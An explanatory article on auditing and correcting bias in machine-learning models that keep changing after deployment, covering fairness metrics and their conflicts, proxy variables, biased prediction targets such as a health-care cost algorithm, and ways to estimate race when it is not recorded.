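# Auditing and correcting bias in machine-learning systems that keep learning after deployment

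## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning, and how bias is measured

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide whom to lend to, interview, treat or investigate. A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer works out from past examples, rather than one that a programmer writes by hand. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, explains the idea with a spam filter. People label many messages as spam or not spam, and the computer looks for features that go with each label, such as certain phrases or sender addresses. The correlations it finds are the model, and the labelled messages are the training data.

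A model is biased when its decisions or errors harm one group of people more than another without a good reason. Bias often comes from the training data. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using records of its earlier admissions as examples. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background, as Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts.

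An organisation can check a model for bias before deploying it on real cases. But many models change afterwards, and so do the people they score, so a gap between groups that was small at launch may grow.

### How a model changes after launch

A frozen model does not change after launch. One example is a table on a clinic wall that assigns points for age and smoking. The same total puts a patient in the same risk category today as it did ten years ago. The patients may be different, but an auditor who tested the table ten years ago tested the same table that the clinic uses today.

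Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data. A bank might refit its loan-default model every three months on the latest repayment records. The new version can weigh every input differently, so two applicants may swap places in the ranking even though nothing about them has changed. The bank therefore has to measure every difference between groups again.

Recalibration is a smaller change that adjusts only how a model's scores map to probabilities. Suppose a weather service finds that it rained on 40% of the days it had given a 30% chance of rain. It can publish 40% for such days from now on without changing how it ranks days from dry to wet. When a model scores people, applying the same upward adjustment to everyone keeps their order but can still push some of them over a fixed cut-off. Adjusting each group separately can also change who ranks above whom.

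In online learning, the model updates as each new observation or small batch arrives. A phone keyboard works this way when it starts suggesting a colleague's surname after its owner has typed it a few times. Because there is no fixed version to audit, any result describes the model only as it was at the time of the test.

The organisation that uses a model may not know which of these cases it is in. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an organisation adopting AI rarely makes all the relevant design decisions itself. For example, an employer might send CVs to a vendor's scoring service and receive a number for each. If the vendor replaces the model, the numbers still arrive in the same format. Unless the contract obliges the vendor to announce changes, the employer can keep citing an audit of the old model.

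### Audits, and what the law compares

An audit is a systematic check against a stated standard. A bias audit compares groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. In US employment, the central statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

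Title VII supports two kinds of claim, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. A hiring model that takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores would raise this kind of claim. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more harshly on one group, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. A model that penalises career breaks, and so rejects more women, could raise a disparate impact claim.

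A difference in outcomes is not enough to decide a disparate-impact case. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, a claim that reaches trial has three steps. The complaining party must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court barred an employer from requiring a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test when neither was significantly related to doing the job.

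The disparate-treatment and disparate-impact theories of discrimination can conflict. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis for expecting to lose such a suit. Anyone who considers group outcomes when correcting a model faces the same conflict.

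US agencies have long used a rule of thumb for the first step, assessing the size of the disparity. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The rule compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives the decision in question. A rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which points to adverse impact under the rule.

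The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. An employer that hires four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. For such cases the EEOC allows evidence from a longer period. That makes sense for a written test that stays the same, but if a model is retrained every quarter, a year's figures combine four versions and may not describe any of them.

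In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they attach liability to unequal effects alone and so push employers to decide by race. The EEOC then listed them for rescission, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the disparate-impact test is in the statute itself, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on it. Several states, including California, Illinois and New York, have kept or widened their own versions of the test, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The ratio has also long been used outside employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as a general convention across fairness research, under the name "disparate impact ratio".

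### The measures on one table

Selection rates don't show whether decisions were right. To count errors, an auditor needs a confusion matrix, which sorts people by what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation, and a flag is correct if the claim really contains an irregularity. The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
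|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, irregular) | 140 | 60 |
| False positives (flagged, in order) | 120 | 60 |
| False negatives (not flagged, irregular) | 60 | 40 |
| True negatives (not flagged, in order) | 680 | 840 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every common group measure is a fraction of these counts. What distinguishes one from another is mostly the denominator.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
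|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all irregular claims ÷ everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ everyone | 26% | 12% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | true positives ÷ all irregular claims | 70% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ all claims in order | 15% | 6.7% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flagged | 46% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ all flagged | 54% | 50% |
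| False positive share | false positives ÷ everyone | 12% | 6% |

Which group the model treats worse depends on the measure. Honest claimants in group A face a 15% chance of a needless investigation, more than twice the 6.7% in group B, so group A is worse off on the false positive rate. This rate matters to claimants who want to know how likely they are to be investigated if they have done nothing wrong. Investigators who want to know how often a flag is a mistake need the false discovery rate. Group B is worse off on that measure, because half of the investigations in group B are of honest people, compared with 46% in group A. The false positive share, which measures the burden on the group as a whole, is also worse for group A.

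The selection-rate gap, also called the demographic parity difference, is 14 percentage points. Whether the table passes the four-fifths test depends on what counts as being selected. If the flag were a reward, such as a job interview, the ratio would be 12 to 26, or 0.46, and the table would clearly fail. Here the flag is a burden, so the favourable result is not being flagged, which happens to 74% of group A and 88% of group B. That ratio is 0.84, so the table passes.

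Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that selection rates are equal across groups. Predictive parity means equal PPV, and equalized odds means that both the TPR and the FPR are equal. Individual fairness instead means that similar people receive similar predictions, whatever their group.

Some of the gaps in the table are also more reliable than others. If the 2,000 claimants were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points either way on the 8-point difference in false positive rates. It would be about 11 points on the 4-point difference in false discovery rates, so chance alone could have produced that difference. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) criticises the usual audit practice of computing a single measure and comparing it with a fixed threshold, such as four-fifths, without accounting for this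 uncertainty. This practice raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when an auditor splits people by race, sex and age together, because the resulting groups are small.

### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement between the false positive rate and the false discovery rate is no accident of the numbers chosen. Write p for a group's base rate and N for its size. The group contains p × N true cases, of which the model flags the fraction TPR, so there are TPR × p × N true positives. It contains (1−p) × N other people, of whom the model flags the fraction FPR, so there are FPR × (1−p) × N false positives. Among the people flagged, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is by definition (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing the false positives by the true positives must give that same ratio, and solving for FPR yields

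FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.857 × 0.70 = 0.15 for group A and 0.111 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.067 for group B. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works, so the identity holds for a neural network, a points table or a human clerk. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, their false positive rates can differ only because of p/(1−p), the odds of a true case. Those odds are 2.25 times as high in group A, so A's false positive rate would also have to be 2.25 times as high.

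Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found support for both claims in data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal TPR, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, a larger share of Black than white defendants had been rated high-risk, which by the same identity raises the ratio further.

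When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the measures in the table cannot all be equal across groups. PPV and the two error rates can match, however, if the model produces no false positives. For example, a cautious model that flags 140 of the 200 true cases in group A, 70 of the 100 in group B and nobody else has a TPR of 70%, an FPR of zero and a PPV of 100% in both groups, although it misses 30% of the cases. Its selection rates still differ, at 14% for group A and 7% for group B. Summaries often make a narrower claim about PPV and the error rates alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it slightly too strongly, saying that the three cannot all match unless the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. Few real models produce no false positives, so the exception matters little in practice.

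Pairs of measures also conflict, some more severely than others. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) works through these conflicts for groups with unequal base rates. Equal selection rates are compatible with equal TPR and FPR only if the TPR equals the FPR, which means the model flags true cases no more often than it flags other people. Equal selection rates are compatible with equal PPV only if the TPRs are inversely proportional to the base rates. In the benefits example, the office would have to catch twice the share of irregular claims in group B as in group A.

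Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the conflict arises there too. A score is calibrated within groups if, among people in each group who receive a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to be true cases, and likewise for other scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can also give true cases the same average score in both groups, and non-cases the same average score in both groups, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. If a group has base rate p, and the average score is y for its true cases and x for its non-cases, then calibration makes its overall average score equal p. So p × y + (1−p) × x = p, and hence x = [p/(1−p)] × (1−y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect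 prediction.

### What the conflict leaves open

Closing one gap does not always widen another. If a better model at the benefits office found ten more of the irregular claims in group B without any new false alarms, group B would have 70 true positives and 60 false positives. Its TPR would rise to 70% and its false discovery rate would fall to 46%, both equal to group A's, while the gap in false positive rates would stay the same. If the model also avoided ten of the false alarms in group A, the false positive rates would be 13.8% for group A and 6.7% for group B, the false discovery rates would be 44% and 46%, and all three gaps would be smaller than in the original table.

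That example assumes better predictions, which an organisation cannot always get. Even without them, a model can meet several fairness criteria at once if people accept small gaps instead of exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows analytically that a large set of models can meet supposedly incompatible criteria when those criteria are slightly relaxed. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs after training. In the paper's experiments, the method improved demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance.

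Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which a score that nearly satisfies all three of their conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This version becomes more restrictive as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, but it still allows some leeway at tolerances of a few percentage points. The amount of leeway depends on how far apart the base rates are and how well the model predicts, both of which can change when the owner retrains the model on new people.

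Someone still has to decide which gap matters most, and the best guide is how the decision will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three uses. In a screening test that leads only to a second look, the worst error is a missed case, which is a reason to equalize false negative rates (one minus the TPR). Equal false positive rates are more important in detention decisions, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. A clinical score that a physician reads against a single threshold needs calibration. An auditor who reports only the preferred measure, though, hides how much that choice worsened results on the others.

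Every measure here except the selection rate is also calculated as if the recorded outcome were true. In the COMPAS debate, "reoffending" meant a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high, and a model can look accurate and well calibrated when checked against that skewed record.

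## Finding proxies and badly chosen prediction targets

The simplest way to keep a protected attribute out of a model is to delete the column that records it, an approach called fairness through unawareness. It often fails because other inputs carry the same information, which is known as redundant encoding. An input, or a combination of inputs, that reveals an attribute the model never received is a proxy. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give as examples a name on a CV, which can reveal an applicant's sex, and a browsing history, in which many page visits taken together can reveal it.

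Suppose an employer deletes the sex column from its records and then trains a model on its past promotions, which favoured men. The records still show who worked part-time and who took parental leave, both of which are more common among women. These inputs help predict the past decisions, so the model gives them weight. Women end up with lower scores, much as they would have if the column had stayed.

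### Where a deleted attribute survives

Some proxies are single inputs. The UCI Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers often use for testing, has a column called "relationship" whose values include "husband" and "wife". Deleting the sex column achieves little if this column remains, because those values reveal a person's sex.

Other proxies appear only in combination. A postcode, an occupation and a shopping pattern may each reveal little about a person's ethnicity but together identify it fairly well. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) calls a single revealing input a "simple proxy" and a revealing set a "complex proxy", terms it takes from earlier work by Weerts and colleagues. A reviewer who checks columns one by one can catch only the simple proxies.

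Proxies are harder still to find in images and text, because nobody has listed the features that a model will extract from them. Ceccon and colleagues trained a neural network to identify patients' sex from chest X-rays, and it was almost never wrong, although an X-ray has no field for sex. Sharma cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on their dialect alone. A reviewer who checked the list of inputs would have found only the text.

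Proxies are a legal problem as well as a statistical one. A claimant can argue that a lender who bases decisions on a proxy for a protected attribute has based them on the attribute itself, which would make the case one of disparate treatment.

### Testing the inputs

An auditor who has the protected attribute for at least some records can begin by trying to predict it from each input separately. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

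The next step is to predict the attribute from all the inputs together. Ceccon and colleagues did this for seven public datasets. The AUC was 0.69 for race in the COMPAS records, 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays. If no single input scores above 0.6 but the full set reaches 0.9, the proxy is a combination of inputs, and deleting any one column will do little to remove it.

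Many organisations use a measure of association instead. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much an input reduces uncertainty about a protected attribute, averaged over everyone. Sharma, citing interviews by Black and colleagues, reports that US lenders look for inputs that correlate highly with a protected attribute, and that some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. The lenders also complained that regulators had given them no concrete metric.

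Measures averaged over a whole population can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few people. Sharma generated 10,000 synthetic records in which 20% of people belonged to a group, and gave 1% of the records a rare value. In the strongest version, about 92% of the people with the rare value were members. The AUC was only 0.51, because the input didn't help predict membership for the other 99% of people, and the mutual information was 0.014. A smoothly varying input had the same mutual information, although only 31% of the people in its most revealing tenth were members. A lender who set a cut-off on mutual information would have to treat the two inputs alike.

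The same problem occurs in real data. In the Adult dataset, being born in the United States has more mutual information with the category "Asian-Pacific Islander" than being born in China, India or Vietnam does, because far more people in the dataset were born in the United States. Yet knowing that a person was born in Vietnam reveals far more about whether that person belongs to the category. A flexible model can single out such a value and treat those people differently, so an auditor also has to search for proxies that cover only small regions of the data.

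### Setting a threshold for small regions

Sharma's test divides the values of an input into regions, calculates the group's share of the people in each, and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold T in any region. Each value of a category such as country of birth can be a region, while the auditor might divide a number such as income into ten ranges that each hold a tenth of the population.

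A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. If a group makes up half the population, there is one member for every non-member overall, and 19 for every non-member in a region where 95% of people are members. A region with the same 95% share is much harder to find for a group that makes up 3% of the population, because members are far outnumbered overall. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence and lets the threshold vary.

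The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let π be the group's share of the population, so that the odds of membership before looking at the input are π/(1−π). Let B be how many times likelier a member is than a non-member to fall in the region. The odds of membership inside the region are then B × π/(1−π). Setting these equal to T/(1−T) and solving gives

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The thresholds below use B = 19. The last column gives the strength of evidence needed to meet a fixed 95% threshold.

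| Group's share of the population | Threshold T when B = 19 | B needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 20% | 82.6% | 76 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

Members can be heavily overrepresented in a region even if they make up only 37% of it. Suppose 300 of 10,000 people belong to the group. If a region contains 30 of the 300 members and 51 of the 9,700 others, members are 19 times as likely as others to be there and make up 37% of it. A flag therefore means that the region has an unusually high share of members, not that the input identifies individuals.

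Two settings, the size of the regions and B, are matters of judgement. If each region holds one person, some region will always be 100% members, and if one region holds everybody, the share is just π. Small regions can also have high shares by luck, so Sharma recommends comparing T with the lower end of a confidence interval for the share. For B, Sharma suggests that reference points could come from the values implied by inputs such as credit scores, which differ between groups but which lenders have agreed to treat as acceptable. This is convenient for lenders, but it ties the test to what the industry already does. Sharma works at Upstart, a US lending platform that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

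The test also requires data on who belongs to the group. Lenders often have to estimate this, and the estimates make the differences between regions less distinct, so the threshold has to be lowered. Because the test examines one input at a time, it can miss several inputs that each stay below T but jointly reveal the attribute, as Sharma acknowledges. It can therefore supplement the all-inputs prediction but not replace it. An input that passes can also fail by the next retraining, even if the list of inputs has not changed, because new residents can move a district's membership rate across the threshold.

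### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

A lender that finds a proxy usually has to either delete the input and lose some accuracy or keep it and accept the legal risk. Sharma proposes a compromise, such as capping the input. The length of an applicant's credit history helps to predict default, but very long histories belong only to older people. A lender could cap the figure at, for instance, ten years. The capped figure would no longer identify the oldest applicants but would still distinguish new borrowers from established ones.

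To do this for any input, Sharma trains a second model, called an adjuster. For each record, the adjuster takes the other inputs and produces a number to add to the proxy. Training penalises a high membership rate in the most revealing region of the adjusted input. It also penalises large corrections, so that the input keeps most of its meaning. The lender needs the protected attribute only during training.

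In the synthetic experiments, every input that failed the test at B = 19 passed it after adjustment. When the original input was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that the model would have lost without the input.

Sharma also tried the method on 2018 California census survey data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Low educational attainment was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covers 11.7% of the sample. Deleting education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version cut the highest membership rate from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education adds. Adding enough random noise to lower the rate to 26% removed nearly all of that gain. But the example depends on a lenient setting, B = 3, which puts the threshold at 28%. At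 B = 19, the threshold would be about 72%, and education would have passed unadjusted.

A more basic problem is that the correction is computed from the other inputs, which the income model also receives. A flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Sharma tests the adjusted input only by itself, so the test doesn't show how well all the inputs together still predict the attribute. An auditor should repeat the prediction from all inputs after any such adjustment, because the score may well have barely changed.

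### How much proxies matter without a biased target

Finding a proxy shows that a model could treat groups differently, but whether it does, and who is harmed, depends a good deal on the outcome it learns to predict. The experiments by Ceccon and colleagues are useful here because they corrupt the training data in controlled ways and then measure the effect on unaltered records.

The researchers looked at three faults: underrepresentation, label bias and proxies. Underrepresentation means that the training data contain too few people from the disadvantaged group. The researchers created it by removing some or all of that group's training records. Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are wrong in a way that counts against the group, as when a dataset lists good borrowers as defaulters. The researchers created it by changing some or all of the group's good outcomes to bad. The table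 shows five of their eight comparisons. The gaps are differences in true positive rate between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, in percentage points.

| Data and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap, original data | Gap, group removed from training | Gap, 20% of good outcomes changed | Gap, all good outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
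| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing a group altogether had surprisingly little effect in most of the datasets, and the gap widened by more than chance would explain only in Adult and the chest X-rays. Label bias did far more damage, but mainly where the inputs revealed the attribute well. In the COMPAS and employment data, where the inputs did not reveal it well, even changing every good outcome made no statistically significant difference.

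The likely reason is that a model can lower the scores of one group alone only if its inputs distinguish the groups. With strong proxies, it learns to predict bad outcomes only for people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group. With weak proxies, it cannot distinguish the groups, so the false records lower the scores of both. In the employment data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group also fell. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the inputs that most revealed group membership, one after another, the same amount of label bias produced a smaller gap.

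This is evidence that proxies amplify label bias. It is much weaker evidence about proxies with an accurate target, because the fairness experiments varied proxy strength only together with label bias. A small case study on unaltered data comes closest to a separate test. Deleting the input most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the gaps in the Adult dataset, while deleting the input most correlated with race barely changed the employment results. But Adult already seems to contain considerable label bias on marital status, according to the researchers' own measure.

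Adding more people from a disadvantaged group, a common remedy, can backfire. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the group's good outcomes changed, the gap was smaller when the group was left out of training, although five of those six differences were within the ordinary variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating this as a reason to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully checked records from such groups for testing, because they are more useful there than in training.

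The study also proposes a "data bias profile", which summarizes a dataset with one number for each fault: the difference in group sizes, the difference in how well a model separates good from bad outcomes in each group, and the AUC for predicting the attribute. The profile has no thresholds yet, so auditors can use it to rank datasets but not to pass or fail one. It also doesn't show whether a recorded difference between groups is real or comes from false records. To learn that, auditors have to find out how the outcomes were recorded.

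### A model that predicts the wrong thing

Organisations often have data only on a proxy for what they want to know. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two situations. Nobody can observe all criminal behaviour, so the COMPAS debate had to rely on arrests. Health needs can be measured, but assessing every patient in detail is expensive, so hospitals use the data they already have. In the second situation, it may be possible to find a better prediction target.

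The best-known example is a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its use at a large academic hospital with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had access, rare for outside researchers, to the tool's inputs, scores and prediction target, and to the patients' later health records. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

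The tool did not use race. Its target was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it was well calibrated for that cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and care for white patients $34,059, so an audit comparing scores with recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Health records, however, showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score. They received less care for the same needs, and cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All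 the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to get transport, time off work or childcare for appointments. The researchers also point to lower trust and to how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the effect on selection. They replaced white patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

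The second figure comes from a simulation that shows how large the disparity was, but no model made those selections. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, using the same method with different targets, the changes were smaller than in the simulation. People still often quote the second figure as the result of changing the target. For example, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a closer measure of need would have produced it.

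| Prediction target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new selection also covered more of the population's illness and less of its spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money had some reason to prefer cost as the target.

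Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score, the share would have been 26.9%. A final human decision is a weak safeguard when the score determines which patients the human considers.

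The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then changed the prediction target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

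### Since the health-care study

Within days of publication, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business makes the tool. They asked the company to show that there was no problem or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), which adds that UnitedHealth defended the product. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identifies the tool as Impact Pro and quotes the regulators' view that discriminatory results are unlawful in New York even if unintended.

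Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that removing inputs can help when no better target is available. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where it takes fewer offences to build up that record. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model trained to predict arrests will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but make it worse at predicting crime.

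Their rule is to leave out an input if it rises with the recorded target but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, among people who are alike on the other inputs. Applying the rule takes judgement because the data usually lack the true outcome. The researchers tried the idea on a synthetic version of the health-care data, which includes both costs and later illness. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients with high needs and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The omitted inputs had mostly helped to predict spending.

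Another approach tries to detect a bad target before anyone trains the final model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) train a small network to compress and reconstruct patient records, and estimate how much data it would need for each group. If the estimates differ greatly between the Black and white patients whom a target marks as high-risk, the two groups probably contain different kinds of patients, and the target may not mean the same thing for both. With 1,024 of the health-care records, about 3% of the total, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total cost. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is encouraging, although the researchers already knew which target was bad.

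Statistical checks like these can compare only the targets that somebody has proposed. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the goal. In the health-care case, someone would have had to explain in writing why spending represents sickness.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. In the study, which took place in Washington State, one group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while another switched to ranking the same high-risk population by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. The two rankings shared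 only about a fifth of their top patients. The new one favoured people with recent diagnoses, denied prescriptions or new social problems over people with many long-standing illnesses.

Clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than the 188 expected without the change. The estimated reductions were 65 for Black patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 106 for white patients, with margins of error wide enough that the true effects could be equal. These results need caution because the clinics were not randomly assigned and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme. The overall reduction of 92 is also hard to explain, because only 31% of patients took part and the estimated reduction among them, 208 visits, would come to about 64 across the whole population.

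The new target still counts visits. A patient who cannot get to a hospital has no visits for the programme to prevent, so a ranking by predicted benefit could miss unmet need, much as cost did.

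## Measuring group differences when group membership is not recorded

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients because the hospital's records listed race. Many organisations don't record it. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans about their race, although mortgage lenders must record it. Health insurers lack the information for most members because it is expensive to collect and some people fear discrimination if they reveal it (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

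An auditor without group data can ask a sample of people which groups they belong to, link the records to a source that records group membership, estimate membership from other information, or search, without specifying any groups, for people the system serves badly.

### Asking people or linking records

Self-reporting is the gold standard for data on race and ethnicity, according to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024). Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that even lenders can ask applicants for this information, if answering is voluntary and the lender uses the answers only to check its compliance with the law.

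A survey costs money, and its results may be imprecise. In the benefits-office example, the margin of error on the gap in false positive rates would rise from 3 percentage points to nearly 7 if only 400 of the 2,000 claimants answered a survey, 200 from each group. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size, which helps auditors judge whether they found no gap because the system is unbiased or because they had too little data.

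A larger survey improves precision but does not correct for who chooses to answer. If claimants the office has wrongly investigated are less willing to reply, the survey will undercount false positives, and the undercount will be largest in the group the office investigates most.

Survey answers about group membership stay valid when the owner retrains the model, so an auditor can test each new version on the same respondents and only has to survey new customers.

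Sometimes another source, such as a census office or an electoral register, already records group membership. A trusted third party can match those records with the lender's and return only group totals, so the lender never learns any applicant's race. This requires legal agreements and a way to match people, but Kallus and colleagues point out that two datasets often share no identifier. The results also leave out anyone who has moved, changed names or never registered.

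Coarser links between datasets lose more information. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, whose public records include self-reported race, to car insurance prices. They had no data on individual policies, so they assigned each voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. These data can show that Black voters live in areas with higher premiums, but not that an insurer charges neighbours differently by race.

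### Estimating membership with BISG

When surveys and links are impractical, US auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and where they live. Health researchers developed it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank. Meta uses it to check who sees its housing advertisements.

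The auditor looks up two figures for each group. One is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, which comes from a Census Bureau table. The other is the share of the group's whole membership that lives in the person's area. The auditor multiplies the two figures and then divides each group's product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ sum of these products over all groups

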